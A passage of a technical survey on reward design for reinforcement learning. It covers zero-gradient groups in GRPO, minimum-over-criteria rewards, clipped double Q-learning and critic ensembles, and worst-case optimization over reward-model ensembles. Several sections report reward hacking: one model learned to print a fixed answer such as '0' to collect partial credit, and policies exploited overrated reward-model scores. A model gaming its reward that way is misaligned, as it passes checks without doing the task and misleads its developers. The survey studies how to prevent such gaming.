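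Another 30% of groups contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of 2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such updates are noisy because the estimate of what a successful output looks like rests on one sample. Training also reinforces whatever else that output contains. Only 7% of groups have two or more successes to compare.

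For a success rate p and a group size G, the share of groups without a gradient is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term covers groups in which every output succeeds and the second those in which every output fails. With eight independent criteria, the second term depends heavily on the policy's starting ability:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Outputs that meet all eight | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 32 with no success |
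| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% | 97% | 88% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 62% | 15% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Larger groups help, but generating them takes proportionally more compute, and they help least where the policy is weakest. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no method of choosing prompts can create a gradient on a prompt with p = 0. By contrast, when the success rate is between 20% and 80%, *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83% of groups have a signal. The 83% figure corresponds to groups of eight.

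Correlation between criteria can help a great deal. If the same 30% of outputs failed every criterion, 70% would earn reward, and only 6% of groups would lack a gradient, nearly all because every output succeeded. In an intermediate case, suppose half of the outputs to each prompt have a 90% chance of meeting each criterion and the other half have a 50% chance. The average is still 70%, but 21.7% of outputs meet all eight criteria and only 14% of groups contain no success.

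The same variation helps much less when it lies between prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, and the other half are hard, with a 50% chance. Overall, 21.7% of outputs still succeed, but 49% of groups contain no success, because 97% of the groups on hard prompts contain none. As *I-SDPO* (2026) notes, the correct calculation for a varied dataset averages (1 − p)^G over the prompts. The result is never lower than the figure computed from the average success rate, so that average can look acceptable even when the policy learns nothing from many prompts.

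### How often groups lose their signal in practice

*EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems, with groups of eight outputs and a reward for the final outcome. The rewards in a group were all equal in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps, and this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Part of the rise may come from problems the model had learned to solve every time, since the count includes groups in which all outputs succeeded. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which also used a right-or-wrong reward, the calculated share peaked at 85% during training.

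Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, compared several rewards on one task. A small language model rewrote questions as search queries, and the simplest reward was 1 if the search found a document containing the answer and 0 otherwise. Before training, they sampled eight rewrites per question and scored the same rewrites with every reward. They then trained a model on each reward and measured how often the top three search results contained the answer:

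| Reward | Groups with a signal | Answer in top three after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriting or training | – | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval score in coarse steps | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Finely graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded score plus expert criteria | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% |

Under the hit-or-miss reward, every rewrite failed in 18.3% of groups, so in most of the other groups without a signal, every rewrite presumably succeeded. The finely graded score produced six times as many useful groups as the hit-or-miss reward, but the trained model's rewrites did no better than the original questions. Accuracy rose above that level only when Bansal and colleagues added criteria that experts had helped write.

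None of these rewards is a minimum over several learned scores, so the percentages don't apply directly to one. Success rates on instructions with several constraints are a closer comparison, because a response succeeds only if it meets every constraint. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), an untrained model did so less than 10% of the time on prompts with four constraints. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight responses contain no success.

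*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with relative performance across training checkpoints. This fits the idea that such problems hold training back, but a weaker model would fail every attempt on more problems even if they didn't.

### Useful bottlenecks and stalled training

Concentrating on the lowest component is useful when the policy can improve it. Suppose the policy meets three independent criteria 90%, 90% and 20% of the time, and so meets all three 16.2% of the time. Raising the weak criterion's rate by one percentage point raises the rate of full success by 0.81 points, while raising one of the strong criteria by a point adds only 0.18. If the reward were the mean of the three, either change would raise it by a third of a point.

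*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames equal treatment of this kind for a failure in training on lists of criteria, because when each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward, a policy can meet the easy ones instead of the one that matters. *Focal Reward* (2026) gave more weight to criteria that the policy rarely met, and the criteria with the most room for improvement then improved the most. Its reward is a reweighted sum, so this result is evidence for emphasizing rarely met criteria, but not for ignoring all the others.

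Requiring every criterion to be met (an AND) gives little incentive to improve when several criteria are weak, because improving one helps only if the others are met too. With eight independent criteria each met 90% of the time, raising one by a percentage point adds 0.48 percentage points to the rate of full success. The same improvement adds 0.08 points when each is met 70% of the time, and 0.0002 points at 30%.

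If one of eight criteria is impossible to meet, every output earns 0 and the policy learns nothing about the other seven. With the mean, the policy can still learn those seven, because the impossible criterion lowers every output's reward by the same amount, which cancels in the advantage. Learning from a minimum over continuous scores stalls in the same way when a broken classifier gives every output 0.05.

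If that classifier's score varies slightly at random, training no longer stalls, but the noise determines which outputs are reinforced. Random scores of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04 would give three outputs advantages of 0, 1.22 and −1.22, the same as in the worked example above, however good or bad the outputs are on everything else. If the rewards were averaged instead, real differences in the other components would usually outweigh such small errors.

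Before training begins, an agent can fail some criteria far more often than others. *DRACO* (2026) applied 21 criteria to 720 attempts by an untrained agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent failed the criterion on using only the allowed tools 2.8% of the time and the criterion on protecting secret values 81.8% of the time. Where the criterion on secrets applies, an AND over the whole list could reward at most 18.2% of attempts. That is still enough to learn from, because about 80% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one that protected the secrets. But such an attempt would earn reward only if it also met all the other criteria that applied.

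### Starting from a more capable model

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, isolated the effect of starting ability by training models to produce one exact film quotation. The reward was all-or-nothing, with a penalty on length:

| Model | Success rate before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
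| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning on examples that included the quotation raised the starting rates to between 8% and 43%, and training with the same reward then raised all four models above 92%. The largest model was among those that had failed without this fine-tuning, so its size did not remove the need for some initial chance of producing the target.

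An AND reward, which gives credit only when every criterion is met, can outperform partial credit when the starting model is capable enough. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and tested it on prompts with six to ten criteria on average. Before this training, the model already met every criterion on 51.4% of the prompts. Training with the AND reward raised this to 58.1%, while training on the fraction of criteria met raised it only to 53.6%. The test counts only full success, which is also what the AND reward measures. On instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation, however, the fractional reward did better, with 64.4% against 56.4%.

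### Curricula and smaller groups of criteria

A designer can also start training with fewer constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) splits an instruction with n constraints into a series of prompts, from one with only the first constraint to one with all n. If the policy meets each constraint independently 70% of the time, the share of eight-response groups in which no response meets every constraint is 0.5% with two constraints, 11% with four and 62% with eight. Training on the shorter prompts can raise the success rate on each constraint before the longer prompts appear.

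When an output fails some of an instruction's constraints, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) deletes those constraints from the instruction, so that the output becomes a correct answer to an easier prompt. It trains on this new pair along with the originals.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds criteria gradually, one every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the earlier criteria always contribute. Under a minimum, a new criterion on which the policy scored badly would alone determine the reward until its score caught up with the others. Meanwhile, the score on an older criterion could fall without reducing the reward, as long as it stayed above the new criterion's score.

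*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the AND to smaller sets of related criteria and adds up the results. Splitting the eight criteria of the earlier example into four pairs would leave fewer than one group in 2,000 with identical rewards. However, passing one pair could again make up for failing another.

### Adding partial credit

Adding a small multiple of the mean to the minimum gives some reward for improving components other than the lowest. Whether this helps depends on whether partial success leads towards full success.

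Clay and colleagues tested a model that solved a particular competition problem 3.9% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, while training with a reward that gave partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They had designed those five steps around the solution to this one problem. A version of the model that they had trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% under both rewards, although it learned to earn much of the partial credit.

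With programming tests, partial credit did not bring a lasting gain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared a strict reward, given only for passing every test, with partial credit for the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, partial credit gave faster progress early on, but the final results were almost equal. With partial credit, 40.9% of programs passed every test, compared with 40.6% with the strict reward. Given 16 attempts per problem, the policy trained on partial credit solved 55.6% of problems, compared with 57.6% for the strict reward. Using partial credit for the first third of training and the strict reward afterwards gave no clear advantage either.

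To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no sampled program passed every test. In 57% of them, partial credit made a program with a fundamentally unsuitable approach more likely and a nearly correct program less likely. For example, a brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, while a program with a better approach and a small bug passed fewer. On average, the updates barely changed the probability of a correct solution.

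A policy may also learn to earn only the partial credit. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a reward of 1 to correct programs and 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer such as "0", and it ended up solving fewer problems.

Rewards that mix partial credit with an all-or-nothing term have had inconsistent results. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) gave up to 15 points for partial success and 5 more for a perfect answer. Accuracy rose from 36.2% to 49.8%, compared with 39.6% for a plain weighted sum of the criteria, but they did not test an all-or-nothing reward. He and colleagues compared a half-and-half mixture with their other two rewards and report an average of 55.7%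 for it, which falls between the other two. However, the three category scores they list for the mixture average 52.8%, which would put it last.

With GRPO, a small coefficient does not limit the added term's influence in groups where no output meets every criterion. Suppose four outputs meet 4, 5, 6 and 7 of eight criteria, and the reward is the minimum plus 0.01 times the mean. All four minima are 0, so only the added term varies. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient and gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the mean were the whole reward. If the last output met all eight criteria instead, its advantage would be 1.73 and the others would all be close to −0.58, so the added term would hardly matter.

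*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this effect in agents that rarely completed long tasks. A small extra reward was catastrophic when GRPO divided by the standard deviation, but benign without the division. Omitting the division is also risky when there are several rewards. *GDPO* tested tool use with one reward for correctness and another for format. Models trained with ordinary GRPO used the correct format 76% of the time, compared with 0% for those trained without the division, although average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A designer who removes the division to keep a mean term small should therefore track every component during training, because the total reward can keep rising even if one component never improves.

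## The minimum of noisy estimates and clipped double Q-learning

When the components all estimate the same quantity, taking the minimum is meant to stop training from favouring options with mistakenly high scores. Researchers have tested this extensively on *critics*, which are learned estimates of the total future reward that follows an action.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose ten options are equally good, and the estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54σ on average, because it is the one with the most positive error. Economists call this the winner's curse.

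By symmetry, the lowest of k estimates of a single option is too low by the same amount:

E[min] = μ − c_k σ

where μ is the true value. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use the approximation c_k ≈ Φ⁻¹((k − π/8)/(k − π/4 + 1)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives 1.56 for k = 10. The exact values are:

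| Number of estimates | Average shift of the minimum | Standard deviation of the minimum | Standard deviation of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.56σ | 0.83σ | 0.71σ |
| 5 | −1.16σ | 0.67σ | 0.45σ |
| 10 | −1.54σ | 0.59σ | 0.32σ |

If σ is the same for every option, the shift lowers all the estimates equally and doesn't affect their ranking. The mean then ranks the options more reliably, because it is less noisy. The minimum can do better when some options have larger errors than others, since it lowers the estimates for those options more.

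Suppose five models each estimate the values of one familiar option and ten unfamiliar ones. The familiar option has a true value of 1, and its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each unfamiliar option has a true value of 0.5, and its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all the errors are independent, an unfamiliar option has the highest mean estimate about 75% of the time, but the highest minimum estimate only about 5% of the time.

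Models that learn from the same data tend to make similar errors. If the errors of any two models on an option have correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all the models share, with standard deviation √ρ·σ, and a separate part for each model, with standard deviation √(1−ρ)·σ. Taking the minimum only acts on the separate parts, so

E[min] = μ − c_k σ √(1−ρ)

With five models and ρ = 0.9, the shift falls from 1.16σ to 0.37σ. The shared error has a standard deviation of 0.95σ, and adding more models does nothing to reduce it. In the example, this is how often an inferior option wins:

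| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest mean of five | 75% | 97% |
| Highest minimum of five | 5% | 88% |

### How a critic's errors accumulate

A critic Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning trains it towards the target

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount, often 0.99. The target contains another of the critic's own estimates, an arrangement known as *bootstrapping*. It allows learning from single steps instead of whole episodes, but the maximum also selects lucky errors, so the target is too high on average even if the critic's errors average zero.

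The overestimate grows with the number of actions. In a simple task with k actions and normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the overestimate after n episodes is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n. With more actions, each one gets a smaller share of the episodes, so its estimate is noisier, and the maximum is taken over more of these noisy estimates.

Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. If each backup adds an error of +0.1 and γ = 0.99, the critic's estimates end up 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 too high. Underestimates accumulate in the same way.

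A robot's joint torques can take any value in a range, so there is no list of actions to maximize over. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy network, the *actor*, to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this also leads to overestimation. A small step along the critic's gradient raises the critic's estimate at least as much as an equally large step along the true gradient would, but raises the true value by no more than that step would. Unless the critic's estimates were already too low on average, its estimate for the updated actor is therefore too high. They confirmed this on two simulated robots by comparing the critic's estimates with the rewards the policy then collected. An overestimate can also reinforce itself, because the actor moves towards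 a poor action that the critic overestimates, and that estimate then enters later targets.

### Clipped double Q-learning

Double Q-learning, an older remedy for overestimation, uses one critic to choose an action and another to evaluate it. If the critics' errors are independent, the second critic doesn't systematically overestimate the value of the first one's choice. Fujimoto and colleagues found that in actor-critic training this reduced overestimation but didn't eliminate it. The critics' errors were related because both learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. In some states the second critic's estimate was even higher than the first's, which was already likely to be too high. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed *clipped double Q-learning*, which uses the lower of the two estimates.

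Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), works as follows:

1. The actor chooses an action, with some random noise added for exploration. The algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state.
2. It samples 100 of these stored transitions. For each next state s′, a slowly updated copy of the actor proposes an action a′. A little noise added to a′ reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the critics' estimates.
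3. Slowly updated copies of both critics evaluate a′, and the lower value enters the target: y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).
4. Both critics take a training step towards y.
5. On every second round, the actor takes a step that raises Q₁ for its own actions, and the copies move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and critic values of 50 and 46, the target is 46.54. Using the first critic alone would have given 50.50.

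The actor in TD3 maximizes only Q₁, which saves computation, so the minimum affects the actor only through the values that Q₁ learns. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a related algorithm that adds a reward for varied actions, uses the minimum in both the critics' targets and the actor's objective (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025, *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*). The gradient for SAC's actor therefore passes through whichever critic gives the lower value for the chosen action.

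Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect of the minimum by removing it from TD3, and by adding it alone to a tuned version of TD3's predecessor, DDPG. The table gives average returns after a million steps on four simulated robots, over ten runs each:

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum | Tuned DDPG | Tuned DDPG with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 564 | 3,819 |
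| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 2,362 | 3,979 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,062 | 1,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 8,401 | 6,470 |

Taking the minimum raised returns substantially on Ant and Walker2d. On Hopper it helped mainly when combined with TD3's other changes, and on HalfCheetah it lowered returns in both comparisons.

### When a low estimate does harm

Fujimoto and colleagues argued that underestimation does less harm than overestimation because the policy avoids underrated actions, so errors in their values spread less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that underestimation may slow improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only seem valuable. But if the policy avoids an underrated action, it also collects no evidence that the action is better than estimated.

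*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) showed the harm underestimation can do in a task with two opening moves. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a choice of eight actions, all with very noisy rewards that have the same average. When that average was 0.1, moving left was correct, and ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest because its overestimates led it to explore the noisy region. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy. When the average was −0.1, double Q-learning was the fastest.

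In *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning*, Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024) found a similar split on simulated robots. They trained versions of TD3 whose targets used the minimum, mean or maximum of the two critics' estimates, or the estimate of one critic chosen at random. The minimum gave the highest returns on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, where the maximum gave the lowest. On Reacher and Swimmer, the maximum did best and the minimum worst. They therefore added a rule that learns during training whether to use the minimum or the maximum.

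### More than two critics

Adding critics makes the minimum lower. Lan and colleagues calculated the resulting bias for a target of the form r + γ max_a′ min_i Q_i(s′, a′), which first takes the minimum over N critics for each action and then the maximum over M actions. They assumed that all the actions are equally good and that the errors are independent and spread evenly between −τ and τ. The average bias is

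γτ(1 − 2t), where t = M! / [(1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) ⋯ (M + 1/N)]

In units of γτ, this gives:

| Critics | Bias with 2 actions | Bias with 8 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

Two critics nearly remove the bias when there are two actions, but with eight actions it takes three or four. The formula also requires the actions to be equally good. If one action is clearly the best, the maximum nearly always selects it and adds no upward bias, so two critics would give an estimate τ/3 too low before discounting.

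Lan and colleagues made the number of critics a tunable setting in their algorithm, Maxmin Q-learning, and tested the algorithm mainly on games with a small set of actions. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried taking the minimum over the whole ensemble on a simulated robot with continuous actions (*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, 2021). With more than three critics, the estimates became so low that training was unstable and performance was poor.

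Chen and colleagues' method, REDQ, separates the size of the ensemble from the degree of pessimism. It has ten critics, and each target uses the minimum of two chosen at random. The actor maximizes the mean of all ten. They proved that, if the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the expected bias of a target depends only on how many critics enter the minimum. A larger ensemble can therefore reduce noise without lowering the estimates. Choosing from five fixed pairs worked about as well as choosing two critics at random.

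REDQ makes 20 training updates for each step in the environment, while SAC normally makes one. This extracts more from each observation but lets errors build up more. When Chen and colleagues ran SAC at the same rate, its bias fluctuated and differed widely between actions. They argue that uneven bias can do more harm than a larger bias that is the same everywhere, since only uneven bias changes which action looks best. REDQ's bias stayed slightly negative and nearly uniform. They also compared REDQ with MBPO, a leading method that learns a model of the environment. Averaged over four robots, REDQ scored 1.4 times as high as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as high at the end.

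*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) objects that the minimum ignores every estimate but one and can be adjusted only by adding or removing whole critics. In its method, TQC (truncated quantile critics), each critic outputs 25 numbers that describe the range of possible total rewards. The algorithm pools the 125 numbers from five critics, drops the highest few, and trains the critics towards the rest. Dropping ten, for example, removes 8% of the pool. The actor maximizes the average of all 125, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and truncating again would apply the pessimism twice.

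| Robot | TD3 | SAC | TQC | Numbers dropped per critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,310 | 2,860 | 3,710 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,120 | 12,410 | 18,090 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 5,110 | 5,760 | 7,030 | 2 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 6,160 | 8,010 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 5,400 | 7,760 | 9,540 | 2 |

Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the number to drop separately for each robot. The best choice for HalfCheetah was no truncation, which agrees with Fujimoto and colleagues' finding that the minimum lowered returns there. TQC also had larger networks and more critics than SAC, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. In tests on Humanoid and Walker2d, predicting a range of rewards and using more critics both contributed to the gains.

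The best setting may also change during training. In *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning*, Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023) give an example in which some critics have errors of up to 0.5 and others of up to 0.4. For this example, their bounds guarantee overestimation with fewer than four critics in the minimum and underestimation with more than nine. Both limits change with the critics' errors. Their algorithm periodically compares the critics' estimates with the rewards collected in test episodes and uses the measured error to adjust the number of critics in the minimum. It achieved higher returns than REDQ on simulated robots.

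### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from recorded experience and can't try new actions. If the critic overrates an action that is missing from the data, no later observation will correct it. Pessimistic estimates also can't discourage exploration, because there is none. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, presents two practical forms of pessimism, taking the minimum over critics and subtracting an uncertainty term from the estimate.

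An and colleagues tested the minimum alone with SAC-N, a version of SAC that has N critics instead of two and uses the minimum over all of them in both the targets and the actor's objective. Under the normal approximation, going from 2 critics to 500 raises the penalty from 0.56σ to 3.04σ. The penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar actions, because training brings the critics' estimates closer together on the recorded ones. When An and colleagues checked this with ten critics, random actions received a much larger penalty than the actions of the policy that had collected the data.

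They evaluated SAC-N on 18 datasets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| SAC with two critics | 16.2 |
| Imitating the recorded actions | 49.9 |
| CQL, an earlier pessimistic method | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

On one Hopper dataset, SAC scored 0.8 with two critics and 100.3 with 500. On the HalfCheetah dataset containing an expert's whole training history, SAC scored 86.8 with two critics, and SAC-N scored 84.5. Extra pessimism did not raise the score where the data already covered good and bad actions well.

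SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on some Hopper datasets because the critics were too similar. An and colleagues compared how each critic's estimate changed with the action. Where the estimates changed in the same direction, they stayed close for actions outside the data, so the minimum hardly penalized those actions. By the correlation formula, 500 critics with ρ = 0.9 give a shift of 0.96σ, less than the 1.03σ from four independent critics.

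EDAC, the paper's second method, adds a training penalty when the critics' estimates change in the same direction. On the Hopper datasets, it matched SAC-N's scores with fewer than 50 critics. On a robot-hand task with only 5,000 recorded steps, it scored 52.1, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N and 25.8 for imitation.

Another weakness of SAC-N is that it takes the minimum separately for each action. Suppose that one critic assigns two actions values of 10 and 0, while another assigns them 0 and 10. A policy that chooses each action half the time is worth 5 according to either critic, but taking the minimum for each action gives both actions, and therefore the policy, a value of 0. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) addressed this by defining a set of plausible combinations of action values and using the combination that is worst for the policy as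 a whole. If that set contains only the two critics' valuations and mixtures of them, the policy in the example keeps its value of 5. They proved that SAC-N corresponds to a set that allows every action to take its lowest value at once. In their tests, which included policies trained on data from very cautious or very risk-seeking behaviour, the new method was more robust than ensemble-based baselines.

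### Whether online training still needs the minimum

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, asked whether general methods for stabilizing neural networks could replace the minimum. They tested 64 variants of SAC on 14 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. Layer normalization, which keeps a network's activations on a steady scale, reduced overestimation more than methods designed to reduce it. Replacing the minimum with general stabilization methods improved performance substantially. Adding the minimum or another form of pessimism to networks that already used these methods often made results worse. The best method varied by task. Layer normalization did well on walking and running tasks but poorly on a set of manipulation tasks.

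*A Tutorial* suggests why stabilizing the network could help with overestimation. In online training, overestimating untried actions doesn't harm exploration, but it can make the critic's parameters grow out of control and leave the critic less able to learn. Normalization may limit this growth without lowering the estimates of uncertain actions.

More recently, Mastikhina and colleagues found that the minimum works poorly for small actors, which need less computation to run on a robot. When they shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its original size and kept the critics unchanged, returns fell and the critics' estimates became too low. Part of the problem was the data the small actors collected. The smaller they were, the worse a full-sized actor did when trained on their data. Replacing the minimum with the mean or the maximum of the two critics raised the small actors' returns, which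 on one task exceeded those of a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The gains were weaker on image-based tasks.

The minimum still helps in some new designs. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) combines it with critics that predict a distribution of total rewards, and reports that it was crucial for stable training. Other recent work reduces overestimation without it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) applies the original double Q-learning idea to tasks with a fixed list of actions, training two networks that each evaluate the other's choices. For online training, the minimum is therefore one of several ways to control overestimation, and it is worth comparing with the mean, especially when the critics use normalization.

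### Limits of the analogy with reward models

Optimization exploits errors in reward models, as it does in critics. But the two learn in different ways, so results about critics don't apply directly to reward models.

An online critic keeps learning from the results of the policy's actions. If it overrates an action, the policy tries the action, the reward is lower than expected, and the critic's estimate falls. Developers usually freeze a reward model before training the policy, so an output that the model overrates keeps its high score however often the policy produces it. Meanwhile, the policy moves further from the outputs on which the model was trained. Frozen reward models are therefore more like offline critics, which also receive no corrections. Two critics were enough for large gains in TD3 but were often far too few in An and colleagues' offline experiments. Developers can restore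 some of the correction that online critics get by collecting new ratings of the policy's outputs and retraining the reward models between rounds.

Pessimism also has different drawbacks in the two settings. When an online policy avoids an uncertain action, the critic gets no data about that action to learn from. A policy trained on frozen reward models may also miss good outputs by avoiding uncertain ones, but the reward models would not have learned from those outputs anyway.

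Critics also bootstrap, meaning that they learn partly from their own predictions, whereas reward models learn from ratings. Suppose that two critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1 at every step, so that the minimum is 0.56 too low. If the actions are fixed and γ = 0.99, the critics' estimates settle about 56 too low, because each target includes the shortfall of the next. The minimum over two reward models with the same errors stays 0.56 too low, and GRPO's advantages cancel this shift if it is the same for every output to a prompt. Chen and colleagues' unstable results with more than three critics are therefore weak evidence against taking the minimum over a large ensemble of reward models. But part of the minimum's benefit in TD3 came from stopping overestimates from building up through bootstrapping, a problem that reward models don't have.

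Critics are also easier to compare with one another than reward models are. The two critics in TD3 train towards the same targets, measured in units of reward, so they share a zero point and a scale. Reward models trained on preference pairs may have different zero points unless developers align them.

Correlated errors affect ensembles of reward models as well as ensembles of critics. Reward models in an ensemble often learn from the same preference data, just as critics learn from the same stored experience, and Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that every model in an ensemble shared. EDAC's results suggest that making the models' errors less similar can achieve as much as adding hundreds of models. But EDAC's penalty requires continuous actions, so it can't be applied directly to text.

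## The minimum over an ensemble of reward models

The argument for worst-case optimization (WCO), which rewards each output by its lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, starts from an inequality. If at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate output y, then

min_i r_i(x, y) ≤ r*(x, y)

where r* is the true reward. A different member can satisfy the condition for each output. One model may overrate lists and another may overrate flattery, and the minimum overrates neither, provided that for each fault some other model is free of it.

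If the condition holds for every output, the policy's average minimum reward can't exceed its average true reward. Coste and colleagues conclude that optimization will then not lead to overoptimization, but the inequality doesn't quite guarantee this. Suppose the ensemble underrates the starting policy, whose outputs have an average minimum of 1 and an average true reward of 3. Training could raise the minimum to 2 while the true reward falls to 2.5. The inequality would still hold, but the true reward would have fallen while the learned reward rose, which is overoptimization.

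The condition fails when all members share an error. The table shows invented scores from five models for three outputs. Its last column gives the uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) score, which is the mean score minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | UWO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: all models roughly right | 1.0 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
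| B: one model far too high | 0 | 0.1, −0.1, 6.0, 0.2, −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.69 |
| C: all models too high | 0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean ranks B above A, and both conservative rules correct this. All three rules rank C first. The models agree about C just as closely as about A, so the scores don't reveal the error. How much the minimum helps therefore depends on how often real errors resemble B rather than C.

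### Five models with different fine-tuning seeds

Coste and colleagues measured this with an artificial true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. To produce the preference data, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, in ensembles of five. The members of an ensemble trained on identical data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

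Coste and colleagues optimized the 1.4-billion-parameter policy in two ways. One was best-of-n with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. The other was 3,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which was then the standard policy-gradient algorithm for training language models on human preferences.

With best-of-n, neither WCO nor UWO overoptimized at all. The mean did so when the labels contained noise. Compared with the average result of using one reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. (Those figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract puts the largest gain at 70%.)

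Most of this gain, however, seems to come from using five models rather than from taking the lowest score. With the 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, the gold model scored the answers chosen by the minimum higher than those chosen by single models 58.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for UWO and 57.8% for the mean. A win rate doesn't measure how badly an answer loses, so it could hide a few very poor choices by the mean.

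Pessimism made more difference under PPO. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on single models only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for WCO and 59.0% for UWO. But WCO and UWO only reduced overoptimization here, and preventing it also required a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score significantly. When Coste and colleagues extended training with the small penalty to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

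During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when it trained on UWO. This growing disagreement shows that training on the mean had moved the policy towards outputs like B in the table.

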